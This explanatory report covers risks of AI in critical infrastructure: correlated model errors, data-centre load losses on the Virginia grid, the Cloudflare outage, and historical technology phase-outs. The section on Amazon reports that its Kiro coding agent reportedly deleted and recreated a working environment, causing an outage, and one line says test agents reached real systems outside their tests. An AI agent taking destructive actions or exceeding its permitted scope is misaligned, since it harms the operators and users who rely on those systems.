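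Rebound effects are another kind of adaptation. When something becomes more efficient, using it costs less, so people use more of it. Economists measure the rebound as the share of the expected saving lost to this extra use. Suppose a utility's staff send an AI model a million queries a month, each using 2 watt-hours of electricity, and a new version needs only 1. The utility expects to save 1 megawatt-hour a month. If staff now send 1.3 million queries, it saves only 0.7 megawatt-hours, a rebound of 30%. If they send more than 2 million, electricity use goes up.

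The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Rebounds that large seem to be unusual in household use. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell estimated that the direct rebound for household heating and driving in rich countries, meaning the share of expected energy savings lost to increased use, was generally less than 30%. That figure is probably a poor guide to AI, because heating and driving are mature uses and people are still finding new uses for AI.

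Operators can use up a safety gain in much the same way. A utility that trusts its model to spot failing transformers might run its equipment closer to its limits. It could then have fewer failures in an ordinary week but less spare capacity in a heatwave.

### Many operators, one mistake

A common-cause failure occurs when several parts fail at the same time because they share a component, supplier, design or error. Suppose ten utilities each use a model that misses a certain kind of fault 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same fault is one in a hundred billion billion. If they all use the same model under the same conditions, the chance could be as high as 1%.

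The expected number of misses is 0.1 in both cases, so no utility could see the difference in its own records. The difference matters to the region because grid operators generally plan to survive the loss of any one large component, not ten at once.

Buying from different suppliers is the obvious remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how much independence that provides. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Good models agree on many questions because they are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

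On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Switching suppliers may therefore provide less protection as models improve.

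Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see how shared errors add up. Each of 20 firms used a language model to rank applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview from any firm. When each firm drew its model at random from a set, around 20% received none.

Using a second model to check the first is also less reliable than it seems. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it tended to overrate models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. An operator who uses one language model to review another's work orders could likewise miss mistakes that both models make.

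This evidence relates only indirectly to infrastructure. The models answered exam questions and rated résumés, and newer ones have since replaced them. Some of the agreement probably comes from questions with one tempting wrong answer, or from mistakes in the answer key. The AI used most directly with pumps and breakers is mostly predictive, and models that operators train on their own sensor data may have less in common. The percentages of companies that use AI aren't enough to judge how serious the problem is, since they don't show how many rely on the same model.

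Shared errors predate language models. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Systems that share a supplier or a protection setting can also fail together, as they did in the 2025 Cloudflare outage and the sudden loss of data-centre load in Virginia in 2024.

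### Ignorance, error and interest

The American sociologist Robert Merton offered a different way to sort these failures in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), which examines why people fail to foresee the results of their own actions. Three of his explanations are especially useful here.

One reason is ignorance. The relevant knowledge may not exist, or it may take too much time and energy to get. Merton noted that because time and energy are scarce, acting on incomplete knowledge can be reasonable. A city does this when it tests only the most likely combinations of failures.

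People can also have the knowledge they need and use it wrongly. Merton thought a common error is to assume that an action that worked before will work again in new circumstances. A city would make this mistake if it opened Braess's road after a successful trial in a quiet month.

The third explanation is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else might follow. Because of its promise to Southwest, for example, Boeing had a reason to avoid simulator training whether or not pilots needed it.

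These explanations call for different remedies. Research reduces ignorance, and an outside reviewer can catch errors. Neither does much about a company that profits from not looking for side effects. Changing who pays for the damage is more likely to influence it. The cases are hard to tell apart afterwards, because a company that chose not to investigate can truthfully say that it didn't know. Records of which warnings staff raised, and when, would help.

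Merton also described predictions that turn out wrong because people hear them and act differently. If New York's forecast of a power shortage in 2033 leads companies to build enough power stations, the shortage won't happen, and the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Such cases make it harder to judge forecasters by their record.

### What can be foreseen?

Engineers can predict many direct effects well. They know how current divides among power lines, so they can simulate the loss of each line in turn. For a grid with 1,000 lines, a computer can easily handle the 1,000 single-line failures, although there are 499,500 possible pairs of failures. The effects of physical dependence are often even simpler to predict. If a waterworks loses power with 6 million litres in storage and its customers use 500,000 litres an hour, it has 12 hours to restore power to its pumps before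 the stored water runs out.

Engineers also list the known ways each component can fail. For an AI model, the main ones are going offline, giving wrong answers, getting worse as conditions move away from its training data, and changing when the supplier updates it. An operator can prepare for a model going offline without knowing whether the cause will be a cut cable, a blackout or an unpaid bill. Wrong answers are harder to prepare for because somebody has to notice them first.

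Governments have made less progress in estimating how likely such failures are and how much harm they would cause. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the nine US federal agencies that lead on critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in their sectors within 90 days. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then reviewed the agencies' 17 assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that all 17 identified uses of AI and 16 identified ways to reduce the risks, but only one addressed how likely any risk was. None measured the level of risk, which GAO defines as a combination of likelihood and harm. Seven only partly matched the proposed safeguards to particular risks, and the other ten did not match them at all.

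The agencies blamed the short deadline, how fast AI was changing and a lack of data on its uses and risks. GAO also found that guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hadn't fully covered likelihood or level of risk. A longer deadline and better guidance would have fixed some of these problems, but they wouldn't have produced a history of failures for a technology operators had only just installed. Precise probabilities would have been mostly guesswork, though a rough ranking of the risks would still have helped the agencies decide which safeguards to pursue first.

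Private operators hold some of the missing information and share it mostly through voluntary partnerships. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports mixed views on how well these partnerships work and little interest in some government initiatives.

DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to improve the guidance and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. Less than two weeks before that date, President Trump ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy. According to GAO, DHS has said it can't develop any sector assessments until part of that review is complete. In July 2026 the recommendation was still open, with a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. Operators can install AI without waiting for the guidance, so by the time agencies use the guidance, many of the systems they assess will already be running.

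## What has already gone wrong where AI and infrastructure meet?

The best-documented problems so far come from the electricity that AI and other computing use, rather than from decisions AI has made. Data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid three times between July 2024 and July 2026. The first drop in demand was about 1,500 megawatts (MW) and the third about 3,800 MW. For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1,000 MW. The grid coped each time, but its planners hadn't foreseen drops like these.

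### How a brief fault moves a data centre to backup power

The fullest explanation of the first event is the January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes the reliability standards that American grid companies have to follow.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cut off the line after 42 milliseconds. Until then, the short circuit pulled the voltage in the area with the data centres down to between 25% and 40% of normal.

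Many short circuits are temporary, as when a branch touches a line and then falls away, so utilities often set breakers to reconnect a line automatically. This fault was permanent, and each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. The breakers at each end of the line made three attempts. Both ends made their first attempt at the same time and their later attempts at different times, so the data centres experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, including the one from the original fault. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

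Even dips this short can disrupt computers and cooling equipment, so data centres have backup supplies that take over instantly. NERC found three main kinds of behaviour:

- Batteries carry the load during the dip and hand it back to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds.
- Rotary systems use a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts. Someone usually has to switch the load back by hand.
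- Some sites also count dips. A typical setting is three dips within a minute, after which the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it.

When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and didn't return for hours. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it.

Most of the loss came from the interaction between two sensible measures, reconnecting a line automatically and protecting computers from a supply that keeps failing. It was a common-cause failure because many sites counted dips in a similar way and so disconnected at the same time.

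### Why a sudden loss of demand disturbs the grid

If demand suddenly drops, generators briefly keep producing the old amount, and the surplus energy makes their rotors spin faster. The grid's frequency follows the speed of the rotors, so it rises above the normal 60 hertz.

Let P be the surplus power, f the frequency and E the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Stored energy grows with the square of speed, so the frequency at first rises at a rate of P × f/(2E). If the machines store 1.5 million megawatt-seconds and 3,800 MW of demand disappears at once, the frequency starts to rise by 60 × 3,800/3,000,000, or 0.076 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would be about three-quarters of a hertz too high after ten seconds. In practice, many power stations cut their output automatically within seconds. In July 2024, the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes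 to settle.

Voltage also rises, but more locally. Heavily loaded lines lose voltage, so utilities switch on devices called capacitor banks to raise it. When the load disappears, the capacitors keep raising the voltage. In 2024 it reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch some capacitors off. NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level.

A voltage rise can have much worse consequences, as it did in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to the investigation by Europe's grid operators, generators disconnected as the voltage climbed, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. That blackout had different causes and did not begin with data centres.

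### The loss of 22 July 2026

The largest loss also began with one 230-kilovolt line. The local utility, Dominion Energy, thinks badly tightened bolts made a connection overheat until a wire pulled free. Wharton (2026) presented the preliminary findings, including Dominion's, in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* for PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
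| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line reconnects and disconnects |
| 07:56:33 | About 2,970 MW of data-centre load leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end tries once more and then stays open |
| 07:57:40 | About 1,099 MW more leaves |
| 08:06 | PJM's balance of supply and demand is back within limits |

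The first group disconnected after four faults in 21 seconds. That would fit the dip counters of 2024, though PJM has so far said only that the likely cause was poor voltage ride-through (the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance). According to PJM, the loss of the first group then raised the voltage enough to make the second disconnect, in a small cascade. But the second group also disconnected ten seconds after the line's last failed attempt to reconnect, so the repeated dips may have contributed.

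The two groups add up to more than the reported total of about 3,800 MW, perhaps because some of the load had already begun to return. Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives roughly 3,000 MW, close to the first group alone. PJM measured a drop in total demand from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or nearly 4%.

The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, when the standard allows 30, and the data centres returned within half an hour. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and should have stayed connected, because the grid had cleared the fault normally. PJM had previously had a similar problem with solar and wind equipment.

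The loss was about two and a half times as large as the one two years earlier. PJM puts the event in between, on 17 February 2025, at about 1,500 MW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying 1,800 MW.

It isn't clear how much of this load was AI. NERC's review describes the 2024 loss only as data-centre load, and its later warnings cover AI training, cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres. Dominion says its two main data-centre clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to verify, but a lot of the computing there is certainly ordinary web and business software. NERC (2026) has also reviewed similar drops in load at cryptocurrency mines. AI makes the problem larger by adding demand, but the same backup equipment would cause problems without it.

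### Why the planning studies missed it

Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they hadn't prepared for a similar loss of demand, because a fault had never before caused so many large customers to disconnect at once. Papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) describe many such losses of demand in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and report that existing planning studies didn't predict them.

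A simulation can predict a data centre's response only if it includes the right settings. These vary with the backup equipment, its supplier and the owner's choices. Grid companies didn't necessarily have these settings, and NERC's standards didn't apply to data centres, so NERC couldn't require their owners to supply them. Many planners also relied on their experience with older kinds of customer, such as factories.

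Engineers could therefore have identified the missing link from the settings, without a better theory of complex systems. Once they know that three dips in a minute trigger a transfer, they can simulate the transfer, change the counter or space out the attempts to reconnect a line.

### Two alerts and a deadline

In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions to the companies that plan and run the grid. The companies had until 28 January 2026 to answer its questions, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. NERC concluded from the answers that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, its term for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar sites.

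On 4 May 2026, NERC moved up to a Level 3 alert, only the third it had ever issued. The draft that went to its board in April sets out seven "essential actions":

1. Planners should list the data they need from computational loads, including protection settings and backup arrangements, and grid owners should make supplying it a condition of connection.
2. At least once a year, planners should study how close areas with these loads are to instability.
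3. They should review an area again when a site grows, changes its settings or takes on a very different use, such as AI training in place of cryptocurrency mining.
4. Grid owners should set up a process for testing sites before they start operating.
5. Planners and grid owners should correct weaknesses on the grid's side so that ordinary faults don't cut off these customers, and should work with data centres to improve ride-through where possible.
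6. Grid owners should install recorders that show how sites behave during a disturbance.
7. Control rooms should set up direct communication with the sites.

Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they faced no penalty for doing nothing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says companies "must implement" the seven actions, but the alert itself does not require them to. The alert also went to grid companies, not to data centres. Under the fifth action, planners are supposed to prevent losses, but it explicitly excludes those that customers start themselves, as happened in Virginia. NERC could only encourage cooperation on those.

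The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, had stronger powers. On 18 June it questioned whether six regional grid operators had adequate rules for large customers, and noted that PJM's rules specified no ride-through requirement. On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, FERC (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit reliability standards for computational loads and rules for registering the companies responsible for those loads. It also ordered a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

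NERC had already proposed the December date, and FERC made it binding, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) explains. The order put no immediate requirements on data centres, according to Wilson, Li and Grostefon's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, acted sooner, publishing a ride-through proposal in November 2025. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that the proposal won approval on 9 July 2026 and took effect on 1 August. The rule defines the voltage and frequency disturbances that large computational loads must withstand. It also covers how they return to normal, since a sudden jump in demand can cause as much trouble as a drop. Henry notes that a draft paper from NERC's working group recommends the Texas rule as the baseline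 for requirements elsewhere.

### What has been filed

NERC's proposed standards passed their final ballot in October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC submitted its proposal at least a month before the deadline. FERC still has to approve the standards before they become binding.

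Even then, NERC's first standards would not by themselves prevent a repeat of July's event. In August, Wharton said they would cover conditions for connecting to the grid and the data planners need for their models. He expected minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

PJM's proposal addresses the July event more directly. In September, PJM (2026) said that large sites should have to stay connected during disturbances that the grid clears normally. The requirement would cover both new and existing data centres, and PJM said it would work with existing sites on a plan to adjust their settings. PJM filed ride-through provisions with FERC on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

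The other five operators have also answered FERC's June orders. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the six filings use similar tools but don't form a single national approach. Regional rules may reasonably vary where the grids differ, but a company with sites in several regions will have to follow several sets of rules.

These filings came 28 months after the first loss in Virginia. That is fairly quick for a new kind of mandatory standard, but the size of the possible loss grew faster. Much of the load was already on the system when David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, said in August that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system".

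### The same switch, used deliberately

Moving data centres to backup power can also help the grid. In May 2026, the US Department of Energy issued an emergency order that let PJM call on large customers with backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves during the hot weather. Another emergency order, in October 2026, also allowed data centres to be told to switch to backup power.

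In July, 3,800 MW of demand disconnected without warning while the grid had enough power. During a shortage, the same drop would free up power equal to about two-thirds of the reserves PJM expected in May. Operators could also ask sites to disconnect in stages and plan for their return. Direct communication between control rooms and data centres, the seventh action in NERC's alert, is therefore useful for managing shortages as well as preventing accidents.

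PJM now wants a permanent version of this arrangement. Under its proposal, new sites of 50 MW or more that don't secure their own supply would, in a shortage, lose grid power before households do. PJM can't disconnect individual sites, so it would depend on utilities and state governments to do it. Existing data centres would be exempt, although PJM's ride-through proposal includes them.

### The Cloudflare outage

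On 18 November 2025, a data file for a machine-learning model disrupted a large part of the web. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses the model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or an automated program. The file lists the traits the model should consider. Cloudflare produces a new version of the file every five minutes and sends it to machines across its network, because the programs it wants to block keep changing.

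Cloudflare traced the outage to a routine change in database permissions. After the change, a database query returned duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file. The software that handles traffic had a fixed limit on the number of traits it would accept. When the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting the file or going back to the previous one. Visitors to sites such as ChatGPT and X saw error messages.

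The failure was also hard to diagnose. Engineers were changing the database in stages, so whether a new file was good depended on which part of the database had produced it. The network recovered and failed again several times, and staff at first suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the automatic updates and sent out an older file. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began, and full recovery took nearly six.

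The failure was in the software around the model, not in the model itself, and an oversized file for a conventional filter could have done the same damage. The case still matters for AI in infrastructure because models that have to keep up with changing conditions need frequent updates. An operator that sends each update everywhere at once exposes all its machines to the same fault, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty security update in 2024. After its own failure, Cloudflare said it would check its own files as strictly as those from customers and add more ways to switch off individual features quickly.

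### Amazon and its coding agents

The reports about Amazon involve AI acting on a running system, though the company disputes their meaning. In February 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an Amazon cloud service had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro had reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper's sources also described a second disruption involving an AI tool.

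Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that the December incident affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region of mainland China, and that the second incident affected no service that customers use.

In March, the newspaper reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages in its retail business, and that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

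The first report relies on unnamed sources, and Amazon sells the tool, so neither account is neutral. They differ more over who was to blame than over what happened in December. If an agent with too much access deleted a working system, then someone gave it that access and the agent also chose a destructive action. Whichever was to blame, the operator of a power or water system should limit what an agent can change and require a second person to approve anything that is hard to undo.

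The Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025 was much larger than the incidents in these reports, and the company attributed it to a timing fault in conventional automation that manages internet addresses.

AI agents under test in 2026 also reached real systems outside the tests.

### Has an AI controller caused a blackout or a water failure?

As of early December 2026, no official investigation appears to have attributed a blackout or a water supply failure to an AI controller. The simplest explanation is probably that few operators let AI control power or water equipment. The surveys described earlier suggest that water utilities, for example, have many trials but few systems in continuous use.

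The absence of known cases is only weak evidence of safety. Investigators can't link a failure to a model if they don't know it was used, and the influence of advisory systems is particularly hard to trace. If a model ranks a transformer as healthy and the transformer fails six months later, the records may show only an ordinary equipment failure.

In February 2026, the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner sells advice about such risks, and its forecast is not evidence of what has already happened. But a configuration mistake could plausibly cause such a failure, since one started the Cloudflare outage.

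## Have governments managed to withdraw or redirect technologies after they spread?

Governments have withdrawn several technologies that were once used almost everywhere, but usually decades after the first warnings. Leaded petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and asbestos are among the best-documented cases. AI in infrastructure is too new to have such a record, so most of the evidence on whether late corrections work comes from older technologies.

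### Collingridge's argument and his remedy

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology. The dilemma is that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee how cars would affect the air. By the time the effects were obvious, other technologies had developed around the car, and control had become "costly and slow".

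Collingridge tried to escape the dilemma by making technologies easier to change. Most others try to forecast better, which he thought was hopeless for a new technology. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping other options open. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the warning signs he looked for: long construction times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases.

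He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a power shortage assume that demand will grow quickly, and build enough power stations to meet it. Customers get used to plentiful electricity and use more, so the forecast comes true. Saving energy or building smaller plants then looks like the riskier choice, although nobody has tested either.

Keeping options open costs money. Suppose a city can buy one large waste incinerator for $100 million or several small ones for $110 million. If incineration turns out to be a mistake, undoing it will cost $90 million with the large plant and $40 million with the small ones. The small plants cost $10 million more now but save $50 million if the city has to reverse its decision, so they are the better choice if the chance of a mistake is above 10/50, or 20%.

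Croy objects that nobody knows these numbers when a technology is new. In 1908, people couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, let alone the damage it would do. The extra $10 million is also wasted if the mistake turns out to be trivial. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge claimed, he can't show that flexibility is worth its price.

The objection holds under complete ignorance, but that is unusual. The city only has to judge whether the chance of a mistake is above or below 20%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly. Croy reaches a similar conclusion. He notes that people could predict the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908, and he recommends that at least some of the options under development be easy to correct.

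### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In 1922, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done experiments. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, tells this history in detail. Needleman was one of the scientists who later fought the industry, so he is well informed but not neutral.

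About a dozen workers who made the additive for leaded petrol had died by 1925. New York State banned the fuel, and after a one-day conference in Washington, the manufacturer stopped all sales while a government committee investigated. This was the best chance to act, because the technology was young, sales had stopped, and a Yale physiologist had told the conference that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed the harm.

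The committee had seven months and studied 252 people. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still reveal chronic disease, and asked the government to continue the research. The government did not continue it, and for the next 40 years the companies that profited from the additive funded all the studies of it.

Their leading expert, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with other workers in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and therefore harmless. Critics pointed out that the comparison group breathed the same factory air, so he tested farmers in a remote part of Mexico, found lead in them too, and kept his conclusion. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that such lead levels were common but not natural. He estimated that people's bodies held about 600 times as much lead as those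 of their pre-industrial ancestors.

Officials in this case knew which question to ask in 1925, but they left it to companies that had an interest in not finding the answer. Their ignorance was therefore avoidable, unlike the kind Collingridge described.

The industry's economic argument was stronger than its medical one. Alcohol also prevented knocking, and Midgley had praised it in 1921, but he put its cost at two dollars a gallon. By 1925 he and his superior were claiming that no alternative existed.

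Catalytic converters, as well as health research, helped end the use of lead in petrol. In 1970, General Motors announced that it would fit converters to new cars to meet the Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The company had sold its share of the lead additive business eight years earlier. In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners, on health grounds, to reduce lead in all petrol. Makers of lead additives sued and won, but lost on appeal in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%.

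The switch from leaded to unleaded petrol could follow the normal replacement of cars because the new fuel worked with existing pumps and pipelines. Nobody had to rebuild a hundred million cars. Petrol stations sold both fuels side by side, and new cars had a narrower filler pipe that the leaded nozzle didn't fit. Older cars went on burning leaded petrol until their owners scrapped them.

Other countries took longer to phase out leaded petrol. In Britain, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, industry pressure shaped policy and officials cited scientific uncertainty to justify delay, until a broad public campaign began in 1981. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in the early 2000s. Most of Africa had stopped by 2006, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of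 lead use in gasoline*. Algeria, the last country to use it, ran out in July 2021.

UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the phase-out of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year. The figure is best read as a sign of scale, because UNEP, the UN's environment programme, led the campaign and the figure depends on uncertain estimates of how lead affects health. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Some American refiners replaced the lead with a compound called MTBE, which later contaminated groundwater.

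### CFCs and their replacements

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which made refrigerators safer by replacing refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs seemed harmless because they hardly react with anything near the ground.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and then reacts with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way, so a small amount of CFCs can thin the layer that protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

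The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Manufacturers argued that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was unproven, and several European governments resisted deeper cuts. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

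As first signed, the Montreal Protocol would only have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But it was easy to strengthen, because its members can speed up the cuts for chemicals it already covers without every country having to ratify the change. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. It probably also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and some of them could sell the replacements.

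Some of those replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely affect ozone because they contain no chlorine, but which do trap heat. Over a century, a tonne of the HFC used in most car air conditioners causes about 1,400 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide. This warming was a second-order consequence of the treaty, since companies adopted HFCs in response to its restrictions on CFCs.

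Replacing CFCs with HFCs was still better for the climate than keeping CFCs, since the CFC used in most car air conditioners was several times worse than its replacement. But HFC use grew as more people bought air conditioners, and HFCs were on course to add an estimated 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Small island states proposed bringing HFCs under the treaty in 2009, and governments agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The Kigali Amendment requires most rich countries to cut HFC use by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries to cut it by 80% by 2045.

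The second correction took only seven years from proposal to agreement, partly because governments already had a treaty, a fund and a scientific panel. Monitoring helped too. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Collingridge looked for technologies that are easy to correct, and here the rules were relatively easy to correct as well. More corrections will probably be needed, since some of the chemicals now replacing HFCs break down into a persistent acid that regulators are studying.

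### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and is cheap to mine. According to the *Introduction* to the European Environment Agency's first report on early warnings, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that its jagged dust had injured workers. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931. It did not decide to ban white asbestos, the last common type, until 1998, and the European Union followed a year later.

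Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, which explains part of the delay. Asbestos therefore fails Collingridge's first test, that people can discover a mistake quickly. But slow onset can't explain all of the delay. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent the disease had been "badly missed".

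In 1989, after ten years of preparation, the US EPA issued a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products. A federal appeals court struck down most of it in 1991. The law at the time required the agency to choose the least burdensome way of controlling a risk, and the court held that the EPA hadn't properly examined milder options than a ban. The judges calculated that banning three of the products would have cost $200 to $300 million to save about seven lives. They also criticised the agency for not weighing the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes without asbestos, which could cause more road deaths if they stopped cars less well.

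Whether or not the ruling was correct, the court's concern about substitutes was reasonable. HFCs, for example, replaced chemicals that deplete the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The burden of proof was the bigger problem, because an agency can rarely show that every lesser measure would fail. The EPA largely gave up trying to ban existing chemicals under that law until Congress removed the requirement in 2016.

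American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few tens of thousands by the time of the ruling. Lawsuits were a major reason, since liability drove most manufacturers out of the market, though only after workers had breathed the dust. By 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims, which had cost companies and insurers around $70 billion.

The EPA issued a new ban in 2024 on white asbestos, the only type the United States still imported. The main remaining users were eight plants that make chlorine, which waterworks need to disinfect water. The agency therefore gave the plants at least five years to convert, and a company with three plants could take up to 12 years to finish the last one. Companies challenged the rule in court. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan the next month.

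The ban also leaves asbestos in existing buildings, which is similar to grandfathering, a legal exemption for systems already in use when a rule takes effect. Removing old insulation can release the fibres, so leaving it sealed is often safer, but electricians and builders can still disturb it. Mesothelioma still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, and other countries mine over a million tonnes of asbestos annually.

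| Technology | Early warning | Government action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | US limits in 1973; last country stops in 2021 | 51 and 99 years |
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | 13 years |
| Asbestos | 1898 | British decision to ban in 1998; US ban in 2024 | 100 and 126 years |

Historians disagree about when the danger of asbestos became clear, so the starting date for measuring the delay is uncertain. Bartrip's *Too little, too late* gives the conventional date as the mid to late 1920s, and names Morris Greenberg among those who argue for an earlier one. Greenberg also co-wrote the asbestos chapter for the European Environment Agency. Counting from the 1920s would shorten the British delay, but only to about 70 years.

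### Warnings and false alarms

The 1898 and 1974 dates come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 case studies of hazards. In a passage reprinted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, the editors conclude that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. Leaded petrol fits that conclusion well, but CFCs fit it less well because nobody knew until 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer.

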